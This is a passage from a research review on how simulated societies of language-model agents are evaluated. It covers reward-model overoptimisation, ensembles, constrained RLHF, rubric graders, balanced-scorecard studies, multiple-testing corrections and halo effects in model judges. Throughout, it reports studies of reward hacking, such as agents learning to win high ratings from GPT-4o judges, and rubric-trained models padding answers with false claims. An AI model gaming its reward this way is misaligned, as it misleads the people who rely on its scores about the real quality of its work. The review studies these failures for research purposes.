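Replacing the earlier method with the goal reward raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.37 and people's by 0.39. Replacing the goal reward with the composite raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. Most of the apparent benefit of the extra dimensions was therefore absent from the human ratings, as would be expected if the agent had partly learned to get high ratings from language models.

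GPT-4o overrated the composite agent's conversations by more than the goal-only agent's, but its ratings of the composite agent correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.87, compared with 0.75 for the goal-only agent). So GPT-4o was better at telling the composite agent's good conversations from its bad ones.

Yu and colleagues also used their reward models to pick the best of several replies from the imitation-trained agent, without further training. With the composite reward model, the agent's goal score on the hard scenarios was 6.85, slightly below the 6.97 it got with the goal-only model. Any benefit from the composite therefore seems to come from its effect on training. They suggest that using several dimensions makes the reward model more robust and stops the agent from overfitting to it.

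The study compares a single measure with a composite score. No agent was trained or selected using separate measures, so the study can't show whether using them would have reduced reward hacking.

### The comparison that is still needed

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) says that benchmarks with a single value can often lead to reward hacking and recommends reporting results on every objective, but it doesn't test whether such profiles reduce gaming. The climate and water studies keep objectives separate but don't measure gaming, and the SOTOPIA study looks for gaming but has no profile. To find out whether separate reporting makes gaming harder, researchers would have to score some participants with a profile and others with a composite of the same measures, then compare how much gaming occurred.

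Such an experiment could use a fishery like GovSim's. Developers would submit instructions for the agents, see their results, and try again over several rounds, with a prize for the winner. The researchers would assign the developers at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What developers see | How the winner is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Single measure | Output | Highest output |
| Composite only | Composite score | Highest composite score |
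| Composite with profile | Composite score, output, equality and survival | Highest composite score |
| Profile | Output, equality and survival | A panel reads the profiles and decides |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of covering more dimensions. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of letting developers see the separate results while the rule stays the same. Comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of the panel's discretion. An experiment with only the second and fourth groups couldn't separate the last two effects.

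The simulation, the starting model, the prize, the number of attempts and the length of each run would have to be the same in every group. The values behind the decisions would also have to be the same, which is harder to arrange. If the panel gives more weight to survival than the composite does, the fourth group will produce longer-lived societies for that reason alone. The researchers could ask the panel to rank some sample profiles beforehand, then choose composite weights that reproduce those rankings as closely as possible.

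They would also need a measure of success that is hidden from developers and doesn't affect any prize. Suppose the official run lasts 12 months. If the agents take 50 tons a month from a full lake, they catch 600 tons. If they do the same for 11 months and then empty the lake, they catch 650. Output rises, equality stays the same if they share the last catch evenly, and survival still covers the whole planned run. Secretly continuing the simulation for another year would reveal the problem, but neither the composite nor the profile would.

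The researchers should record both how often developers game the measures and how well the societies do on the hidden test, because a second measure can increase gaming and still improve the outcome, as in the earlier example of agents who made empty offers of help. People who don't know which group a submission came from could read its instructions and transcripts and decide whether the developer gamed the measures.

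The experiment would need about 120 independent submissions in each group. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 30 per cent of submissions in one group gamed the measures and 15 per cent did in the other. Several attempts by the same developer wouldn't count as independent. Language models could act as the developers in a cheaper first version, though people might respond differently to a panel than the models do.

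Automated searches offer a simpler way to test whether separate objectives make the search itself less likely to exploit errors. *MOAE* (2026) describes a search that changes how a language-model agent plans, uses tools and checks its work, without retraining the model. The search records each candidate's results on separate objectives and tries to keep candidates with different trade-offs. *MoMHa* (2026) applies multi-objective optimisation to harnesses, the software around a language model, with accuracy, safety and token use as the objectives. Researchers could run a search of this kind twice with the same budget, keeping the Pareto front in one run and the candidates with the best composite scores in the other. They could then apply the same final selection rule to both sets and check the winners on a hidden measure.

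That version would leave out the panel, whose discretion is the part of the argument most likely to weaken over time. Developers who see which profiles win will gradually learn what the panel prefers. The main experiment should therefore run for enough rounds to test whether any advantage of the profile lasts after developers learn those preferences.

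## Language models trained on one reward measure and on several

Language model training provides some of the evidence that simulated societies lack. Researchers can increase the optimisation pressure step by step and compare the proxy with a better measure of the goal at each step. They can also do this with several proxies instead of one. These experiments study a single model answering prompts rather than a society, but the proxies fail in familiar ways.

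### One reward model under increasing pressure

Developers can't ask people to rate every answer during training, so they have people compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model can then score any answer as a proxy for human judgement.

The simplest way to optimise this proxy is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n applies more optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning can apply even more, because it trains the model to write high-scoring answers.

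Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a learned reward model affects the goal it is meant to represent. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

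The fall depends on how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. Researchers measure this with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the new answers follow the same distribution as the old ones and grows as they drift apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then for best-of-n sampling

Gain in reference score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β.

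| d | KL divergence | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

Under this formula, the gain always peaks at half the distance at which it falls to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is slightly different, with a slower decline after the peak.

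In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling needs about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same divergence, while choosing the best of 64 reaches only about 3.2.

Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher reference scores. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, and its reference score peaked at almost the same distance. The fall after the peak also shows that the reward model's errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise, which would only have slowed the rise.

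These models are now old, but researchers still study the subject. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a new formula using a 70-billion-parameter reference and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They too warn that performance can level off or get worse beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

### Several reward models for the same goal

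An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Each model is a proxy for the same goal, not a measure of a different dimension, and the developer combines their scores into a single reward.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is the variance of the five scores multiplied by a chosen weight, which is 0.5 in this invented example:

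| Answer | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Fools one member | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Fools every member | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

Under the mean, the answer that one member overrates ranks above the sound answer. The minimum and the penalty both correct this, but no rule in the table corrects the ranking when all five members overrate an answer.

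With best-of-n sampling, all three rules improved the final reference score by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement reached about 75 per cent. With these labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

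Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, and it noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They used real human preferences and varied the reward models more thoroughly. Some ensembles had members that shared their *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, while others had members that were pretrained separately. Members scored about equally well on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time.

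The researchers used each kind of reward model to choose summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting model's.

| Reward used to choose summaries | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Most of the gain depends on separate pretraining, which fits the earlier calculation that averaging helps less when errors are correlated. Even separately pretrained members were not independent enough, and they all gave high scores to the same tricks. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length. Those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out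 numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

The two studies reach different conclusions about the best way to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. The conservative rules did slightly better when the reward models were small. Coste and colleagues also used fairly small reward models, and saw the mean fail when the labels were noisy. The results probably differ because conservative rules help most when individual reward models make large errors of their own. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also favors the minimum, so the question isn't settled.

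### Thresholds for each component

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used a reward that combined two measures to train GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, to continue conversations. One measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the replies by an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

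When either component was optimised alone, the reference score rose and then fell. The turning point is called a *proxy point*. When the two components were considered together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. A developer therefore can't find a safe level for each component separately and assume those levels will still be right when training uses both.

They then used the joint proxy points as thresholds in three new training methods:

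| Method | What training aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The highest weighted sum, without moving too far from the original model | Worse than floors or exact targets |
| Floors | Each component at or above its threshold, as close as possible to the original model | Among the best two, but exceeded the threshold for intent |
| Ceilings | The highest weighted sum with every component at or below its threshold | Unstable, and worse than the other new methods |
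| Exact targets | Each component at its threshold, as close as possible to the original model | Slightly the best at the end of training |

The method with exact targets keeps changing the weights. A component's weight rises when the component is below its threshold and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, so that training pushes the component back down. Setting both thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results.

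This result suggests that more of a measured quality is not always better. A floor stops training from neglecting a component but can still let training push it past the point where it tracks the goal. The evidence comes from one task with two components, and the method needs some access to the reference measure to find the thresholds.

Training of this kind can also cycle around the right balance, and the usual guarantees apply to an average over training, not to the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem when there is one main objective and the others must meet minimum thresholds.

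### Rubrics with many criteria

Developers now often train models on rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might ask whether the answer names the likely cause and tells the patient when to seek urgent care. Another language model, the *grader*, checks each criterion. The usual reward is

Reward = total weight of the satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

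A rubric gives a readable result for each criterion, so it resembles a profile much more than a single reward model does. But training uses only the combined score, and models still learn to exploit it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong grader. They checked the answers with three more capable models as judges. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three judges rejected.

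With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't rise over time. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion or crediting a claim the answer never stated.

A better grader did not fix gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the three judges compare its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The judges also rated separate qualities on a scale from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

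| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. The likely cause is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

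As with secrets in SOTOPIA, separate measures showed a decline that the combined score did not show, because they covered qualities that the rubric mostly left out. The evidence is limited because all the judges were language models, the researchers ran each training setup only once, and the link with the rubric's weights is a correlation.

They also found a warning sign that takes less compute. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the judges' score. When the grader was weak, its score kept rising and so was no use as a warning.

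### Changing the criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern on questions from outside the training data. On medical questions, the training grader's score climbed to 72 per cent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell. If the stronger judge had only been too strict by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

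Yang and colleagues randomly left out some criteria at each training step to make the rubric harder to exploit. They scored all the answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, which kept the comparison fair. The table gives results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of results are the stronger judge's average scores late in training.

| Criteria left out at each step | Medical | Science | Fall from peak, science |
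|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Leaving out criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and had little effect on the peak. This fits the earlier point that choosing a dimension at random doesn't change an agent's expected reward. Yang and colleagues show that leaving out criteria barely changes the average training signal but does change the noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this noise discourages narrow tricks, but don't claim to have established the mechanism.

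Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover much the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5 per cent of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving out the whole group raised the stronger judge's score further.

### Which aggregation rule holds up best

The weighted mean is the default for rubrics. Its main weakness is that an answer that misses a critical criterion can compensate by satisfying several easy ones.

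Two proposals limit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria and gives an answer credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more.

Floors can stop a model from learning from some prompts, because the common training method compares several answers to the same prompt and the model learns nothing if they all score zero. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that scoring each criterion only as met or unmet also produces many ties. Finer scores bring back the problem that a criterion's range acts like a weight, because a grader may separate good answers from bad ones more widely on some criteria than on others.

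A weighted mean also treats criteria as unrelated, so an answer may earn credit for giving the right dose of the wrong drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes linking dependent criteria in a graph before calculating the reward.

None of these rules is best everywhere. Floors make the most sense for essential criteria, and conservative rules make the most sense for reward models that are small or have noisy training data. More sophisticated weighting may not help. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad did worse than the plain weighted mean.

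No rule can penalise a fault that none of the measures detects. If one grader checks every criterion, its biases can affect all of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the true reward plus bias and noise, where the bias includes favouring long or flattering answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training, which could help with missing criteria.

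### From single models to populations

The main experiments compare different designs, and few of them compare one measure with several:

| Study | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One proxy under different amounts of pressure |
| Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues | One proxy with several proxies for the same goal, combined by a formula |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Two components with fixed weights and with thresholds |
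| Mahmoud and colleagues | Combined rubric scores from a weak and a strong grader |
| Yang and colleagues | A fixed rubric and one that changes at each step, both combined into one score |

Thresholds come closest to keeping dimensions separate, because a high score on one component can't make up for missing the threshold on another. But they are still a fixed rule that training can optimize for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes another option, in which a grader model takes in all the criteria and gives one overall score without a formula. This allows some of the discretion of an evaluator reading a profile, but over many attempts the trained system can learn what the grader scores highly. None of these experiments tests a person who reads a profile and decides what to do.

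These results apply most directly to simulated societies in which a language model scores the agents' behaviour. In SOTOPIA, for example, adding dimensions to the reward raised the ratings given by GPT-4o far more than those given by people. The results apply less directly to a measure that the simulation counts exactly, such as tons of fish caught. Agents can't raise that count by pleasing a judge, though they can still game it in other ways.

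In these experiments, the prompts don't react when a language model changes how it answers, but agents in a society respond to one another. A threshold that is safe when one agent learns may therefore be unsafe when all of them do. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the safe level of one component shifted even with only two components and one model, and a society has many more interactions of this kind. If every agent runs on the same model, a trick that works for one will probably be available to the rest.

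The specific numbers, such as a KL divergence of 10, therefore shouldn't be applied to societies. The reference score's rise and fall is a more general warning, because it has appeared with reward models, simple text measures and rubrics. Researchers can also check a reference measure throughout training, not just at the end, even when it is expensive. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost twenty times as much as the training grader, so they used it only every 20 steps. In a simulated society, the equivalent could be an occasional extended run, like the hidden extra year in the proposed fishery experiment.

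## How evaluators read a set of separate measures

The argument that separate measures make gaming harder depends on evaluators reading the whole profile and responding to it sensibly. Accounting researchers have studied how well people do this, because many companies judge their divisions with a *balanced scorecard*. Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the scorecard in 1992 because they thought companies relied too heavily on financial results. It lists financial measures alongside measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. The scorecard is very close to a profile because it gives no guidance on how to combine such dissimilar measures, an omission that *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (Meyer, 2003) criticises.

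### Common measures and unique measures

The best-known experiment is in *The Balanced Scorecard* (Lipe and Salterio, 2000), which studied how people judge two divisions of a clothing company from their scorecards. Each scorecard had sixteen measures. Eight were common to both divisions, such as return on sales, and eight were unique to that division, such as sales per square foot for one and catalogue sales for the other.

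The participants were 58 MBA students, who also read a description of each division's strategy. According to a summary by Taylor (2004), they rated a division more highly when it did well on the common measures, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect. The students therefore largely ignored the unique measures, the half of the scorecard designed to reflect each division's own strategy.

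Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, suspected that the differences in the original experiment had been too small to notice. Results there averaged about 6.5 per cent above target in the weak condition and 10.6 per cent in the strong one. They reused the materials but set results 20 per cent above or below target. The table gives the average ratings, out of 100, from 38 students.

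| | Unique measures above target | Unique measures below target |
|---|---|---|
| Common measures above target | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Common measures below target | 75.0 | 68.8 |

These students did use the unique measures. Moving those measures from below target to above it raised the average rating by 13.5 points, while the same change in the common measures raised it by 8.7.

Two features of the later experiment help reconcile its result with the earlier one. Each student saw two divisions with the same pattern of results, so nobody had to compare a division that was ahead on the common measures with one that was ahead on its unique measures. The students had also read about scorecards and practised building one.

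Weiler (2020), in *Mitigating Common Measures Bias*, asked students to evaluate two divisions. One division always did better, beating its targets by 8 per cent while the other beat them by 2. Its lead was on the common measures for some students and on the unique measures for others. The 108 students who completed the task relied on the common measures.

Half of the participants then watched a three-minute video about the scorecard and the value of looking beyond financial results, while the other half watched one about semicolons. Afterwards, the first group reported giving more weight to non-financial measures. But Weiler found that only the weight on financial measures predicted how their ratings had changed. A second experiment with a hands-on exercise had much the same result. Evaluators' reports of their own weights are therefore weak evidence of how they decide.

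Better information may help evaluators more than a reminder. In *The Balanced Scorecard*, Banker, Chang and Pizzini also found that evaluators relied more on common measures than on unique ones. But when the researchers explained how particular measures were linked to a division's strategy, evaluators relied on those measures more than on the common ones.

Arya, in *On the Use of Customized vs. Standardized Performance Measures*, offers an economic justification for relying on common measures, while accepting that customised measures may fit a unit's goals more closely. Common measures also let evaluators compare units directly, which is impossible with a measure that exists for only one unit.

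People who compare simulated societies will often have to choose between measures that many simulations share and measures specific to one. Nearly every commons simulation has measures of efficiency and equality, but only Clean-up has a count of the waste cleared. Someone comparing designs tested in several simulations will probably rely mainly on efficiency and equality.

Missing values have a similar effect. Readers may simply drop equality from a comparison that includes extinct societies.

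Customisable simulators could make the problem more common. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) describes VirT-Lab, which lets users set up a team and its task in ordinary language and configure the metrics. Two research groups using it could easily end up with few measures in common.

### A bank's bonus scheme

In these experiments, students rated invented managers. In a 2003 paper, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied real bonuses at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank. The bank gave its managers scorecards but let their supervisors decide how much each measure counted.

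According to Martin's summary of the results, supervisors gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones. They did not consistently favour the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results, although those were arguably the most informative ones on the scorecard. They also ignored some measures, considered factors that weren't on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

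The supervisors' changing criteria must have made the bonuses hard to predict, but this study gives little reason to think that their discretion reflected the goal. In a simulated fishery, the stock of fish gives an earlier warning of collapse than the monthly catch does, but a reader who weighed measures as these supervisors did might give the stock no extra weight.

The supervisors also gave more weight to measures that had targets. If other evaluators do the same, the healthy ranges that Akkil and colleagues suggested for some of the Emergence World indicators could draw attention away from the others.

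Kaplan himself was cautious about linking scorecards to pay. In a conversation quoted by Meyer, he said that firms should first use the measures for several months, or even a year, to gain confidence in them. Researchers can similarly use a new outcome metric to describe runs for a while before they use it to select systems.

### Mistaking a measure for the goal

Even someone who reads every measure may forget that each one is only a proxy. Accounting researchers call this *surrogation*. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments in which people were most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less prone when it depended on several.

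Surrogation can happen without pay, though pay makes it worse. *Surrogation* reports that the presence of a measure is enough to cause it, partly because keeping the measure and the goal apart takes mental effort. A reader with no stake in a simulation can therefore also mistake a measure for the goal.

Choi and colleagues compared one measure with several, and all of the measures counted towards one person's pay, which is closer to a composite score than to a profile. Their measures also described the same goal, whereas a profile often has only one measure for each dimension. Adding survival and output to a report may therefore not remind readers that the Gini coefficient is an imperfect measure of equality.

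A second measure of equality might distinguish groups that have the same score on the first. In the opening section, three groups of four agents had very different catches but the same equality score of 0.75. The poorest agent's share of the catch was 10 per cent in the first group, 17 per cent in the second and zero in the third.

Some evidence suggests that a broader set of measures can improve people's understanding of a system. In *Balanced scorecards, mental models, and organizational performance*, Ritchie-Dunham had 118 MBA students run a simulated wireless telephone company. Some saw a purely financial scorecard and others saw a balanced one. The company's long-term financial performance differed significantly between the two groups, and the balanced scorecard had a positive effect on the students' mental models. The experiment compared a narrow set of measures with a broad one and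 did not test composite scores.

### Implicit weights

An evaluator who reads the profiles of societies A and B and picks A has accepted 0.35 less equality in return for 0.25 more output and 0.25 more survival, even if they never thought about weights. If the choice reflects a weighted mean, the weight on equality must be below about 0.42. If the same evaluator would switch to B when A's equality fell from 0.30 to 0.20, the weight must also be above about 0.36. A few more choices would show whether the evaluator is consistent.

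Ratings can reveal implicit weights too. In the experiment by Gagne and colleagues, the two sets of measures together added 22.2 points, of which the unique measures accounted for 13.5, or about 61 per cent. The students' ratings also suggest an aggregation rule closer to a minimum than to an arithmetic mean. Missing the targets on one set of measures lowered a division's rating by 16 to 21 points, but missing them on the other set as well lowered it by only another 1 to 6. With only 38 students, this pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

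Companies often make the weights explicit. According to Knowledge at Wharton, many rate each measure's strategic importance and then take a weighted average, while others use arbitrary weights. People can criticize even arbitrary weights when they can see them, but the bank's employees had no formula to examine.

Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, make the case for leaving the weights to judgement. Kaplan is the co-inventor of the scorecard, so he has an interest in defending it, but the argument is a good one. They describe pay that includes the term

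β(σ) × p

where p is measured performance and β is its weight. The weight depends on σ, something that both the manager and the employee can see but that an auditor or a court can't verify. It can therefore respond to circumstances that nobody could write into a contract.

An evaluator of simulated societies can use the same kind of judgement. If the transcripts show that the agents took equal catches because they had agreed to empty the lake together, the evaluator can give equality less weight for that run, whereas in a fixed weighted mean it would have the same weight as in every other run.

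In this model, both sides have to see the reason for the change. The complaints at the bank suggest that employees either couldn't see the supervisors' reasons or didn't accept them. Gibbons and Kaplan argue that managers who develop a scorecard together reach an understanding of how they will use it, and that a company can't get this understanding from a ready-made set of measures. Researchers who adopt another team's indicators may lack it too.

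### Chance findings and selective reporting

The more measures a report contains, the more likely it is that one of them will show a difference by chance. Suppose a researcher runs two identical systems many times, compares them on eleven independent indicators, and tests each difference at the 5 per cent level. At that level, a test wrongly finds a difference 5 per cent of the time when there is none. The chance of at least one false difference is

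1 − 0.95^11 = 0.43

| Independent indicators | Chance of at least one false difference | Chance that at least one favours a particular system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% |
| 7 | 30% | 16% |
| 11 | 43% | 24% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

The last column matters to a developer who hopes their own system will win. With eleven indicators, the developer has about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant advantage that doesn't exist.

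Positive correlations between the indicators usually lower these figures. But researchers can also calculate the same indicator in several ways, such as computing the Gini coefficient over survivors or over everyone, and each version adds another chance of a false positive. Comparing more systems also adds tests. Five systems make ten pairs, so eleven indicators produce 110 comparisons. If all the systems were identical, an average of 5.5 of these comparisons would be false positives.

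Selective reporting turns these accidents into misleading results. If a researcher publishes only the indicator on which their system did best, the number may be accurate, but readers will take it much more seriously than they should because they don't know about the other ten.

The simplest remedy is for researchers to decide before the runs which indicators they will use and which direction counts as better for each. The direction isn't always obvious. More credit transfers could mean that a town has a lively economy or that its agents are constantly begging, and a researcher who decides afterwards can choose the more flattering interpretation.

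Predicting the direction of a difference also makes a test more sensitive. Gagne and colleagues predicted that good common measures would raise the ratings. Their p-value of 0.056 covers differences in both directions, and counting only the predicted one would halve it to 0.028.

Researchers can also correct for the number of tests. The table applies three standard corrections to eleven invented p-values: 0.001, 0.0048, 0.012, 0.030 and seven above 0.10.

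| Method | How it works | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Accept every p-value up to 0.05 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Accept every p-value up to 0.05/11 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stop at the first that fails | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the highest-ranked p-value that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/11, counting from the smallest, and accept it and all smaller ones | 3 |

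Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of reporting any false difference at or below 5 per cent. Holm is at least as good as Bonferroni at finding real differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except that it is simpler. Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict. With independent tests, it keeps the expected share of false differences among those reported at or below 5 per cent, which suits a first look at a new simulation better than final conclusions.

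Correcting for multiple tests makes real differences harder to detect. If a single test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, a Bonferroni correction for eleven tests lowers that chance to about 49 per cent. Restoring it to 80 per cent takes roughly 70 per cent more runs, which are easy to add in a small grid world but much harder in a town where language-model agents run continuously for weeks.

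Publishing every indicator lets readers count the tests and apply a correction if the researchers didn't. The published set should include the indicators that came out badly and those with no value.

A composite score needs only one test if the researcher fixes its formula before the runs, so the chance of a false difference stays at 5 per cent. Choosing the weights afterwards removes this advantage, because trying several formulas and publishing one is just as misleading as picking one indicator from several.

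### When a language model supplies the ratings

In simulations such as SOTOPIA, a language model judges several dimensions of the same conversation, and one overall impression may influence all of its ratings. Psychologists call this the *halo effect* in people. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on different qualities were too closely correlated to be plausible.

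Suppose a judge with a strong halo effect rates the three societies, so that each rating is halfway between the society's true value on that dimension and its average across all three dimensions.

| Society | Output | Equality | Survival | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true values | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| A, judge's ratings | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C, true values | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
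| C, judge's ratings | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

The means don't change, so an equal-weight composite stays the same. But the differences between dimensions shrink by half. A's inequality looks much milder, and A would now pass a floor of 0.40 on equality. This kind of halo effect makes the profile less useful, because the profile's main advantage is that it can show when a dimension is neglected.

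If a judge's overall impression is wrong, the ratings will also share the same error, so seven ratings from one judge provide less evidence than seven independent ratings. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the seven reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.75 independent ratings would. At a correlation of 0.8, it is equivalent to averaging 1.2.

Some results in earlier sections suggest that model judges can tell dimensions apart. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges gave higher ratings for completeness after training but lower ones for correctness. GPT-4o gave SOTOPIA agents trained on the composite higher ratings for achieving their goals but lower ones for keeping secrets. A judge with only one overall impression would have moved these ratings in the same direction. However, both differences may have been easy to spot, and neither study rules out a weaker halo effect.

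Ratings can be highly correlated because the qualities they measure tend to occur together. Societies that last longer often produce more, and agents who treat each other well may reach better agreements.

Researchers can test for a halo effect by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could take a conversation in which two agents agree how to divide a catch, and make one agent's language ruder while leaving the agreement and its consequences unchanged. The relationship rating should fall, but the rating for achieving the agent's goal should not. If both ratings fall across many pairs of original and edited conversations, the judge's impression of the agent is affecting its rating of the result.

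Asking for each rating in a separate prompt may reduce the effect, since the judge can't copy its earlier answers, but it could still form the same impression every time. Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A judge is unnecessary when the simulation already records the answer, as it does with fish, credits and deaths.

### A headline score with its components

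Researchers can publish a composite score as the main result and list its components alongside it. Readers then get a ranking with visible weights and can use the components to look for weaknesses or apply their own weights.

The closest experimental evidence for this format is a 2004 scorecard study by Roberts and colleagues, which Weiler describes. Participants rated each of the sixteen measures separately, a formula combined their ratings, and they could then adjust the result. This procedure reduced their bias towards common measures. However, participants had to consider every measure before they saw the overall score, so the study doesn't show that readers of a published headline score would do equally well. Readers who see the headline score first may never look at the components.

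The *Doing Business* report also used this format, and its published results for each topic did little to expose the altered data. The format also does not change agents' incentives if the evaluator rewards only the headline score.

It works better if the headline comes with warnings about what it hides. With equal weights and a floor of 0.40 on each dimension as a warning level, the entry for society A could be:

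| Headline | Output | Equality | Survival | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Equality is below 0.40. A ranks above B only if equality has a weight below 0.42. |

Falling below the floor here triggers a warning instead of setting the score to zero, so a tiny change in equality can't reverse the whole ranking. If a component has no value, the researchers should leave the headline score blank unless they decided beforehand how to fill in missing values.

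Evaluators should be free to overrule the headline score, as long as they record when and why. After enough decisions, researchers can compare the evaluators' choices with the formula's on a measure that neither used, such as whether the society survives an extra year. If the formula's choices do better, evaluators should overrule the score less often.
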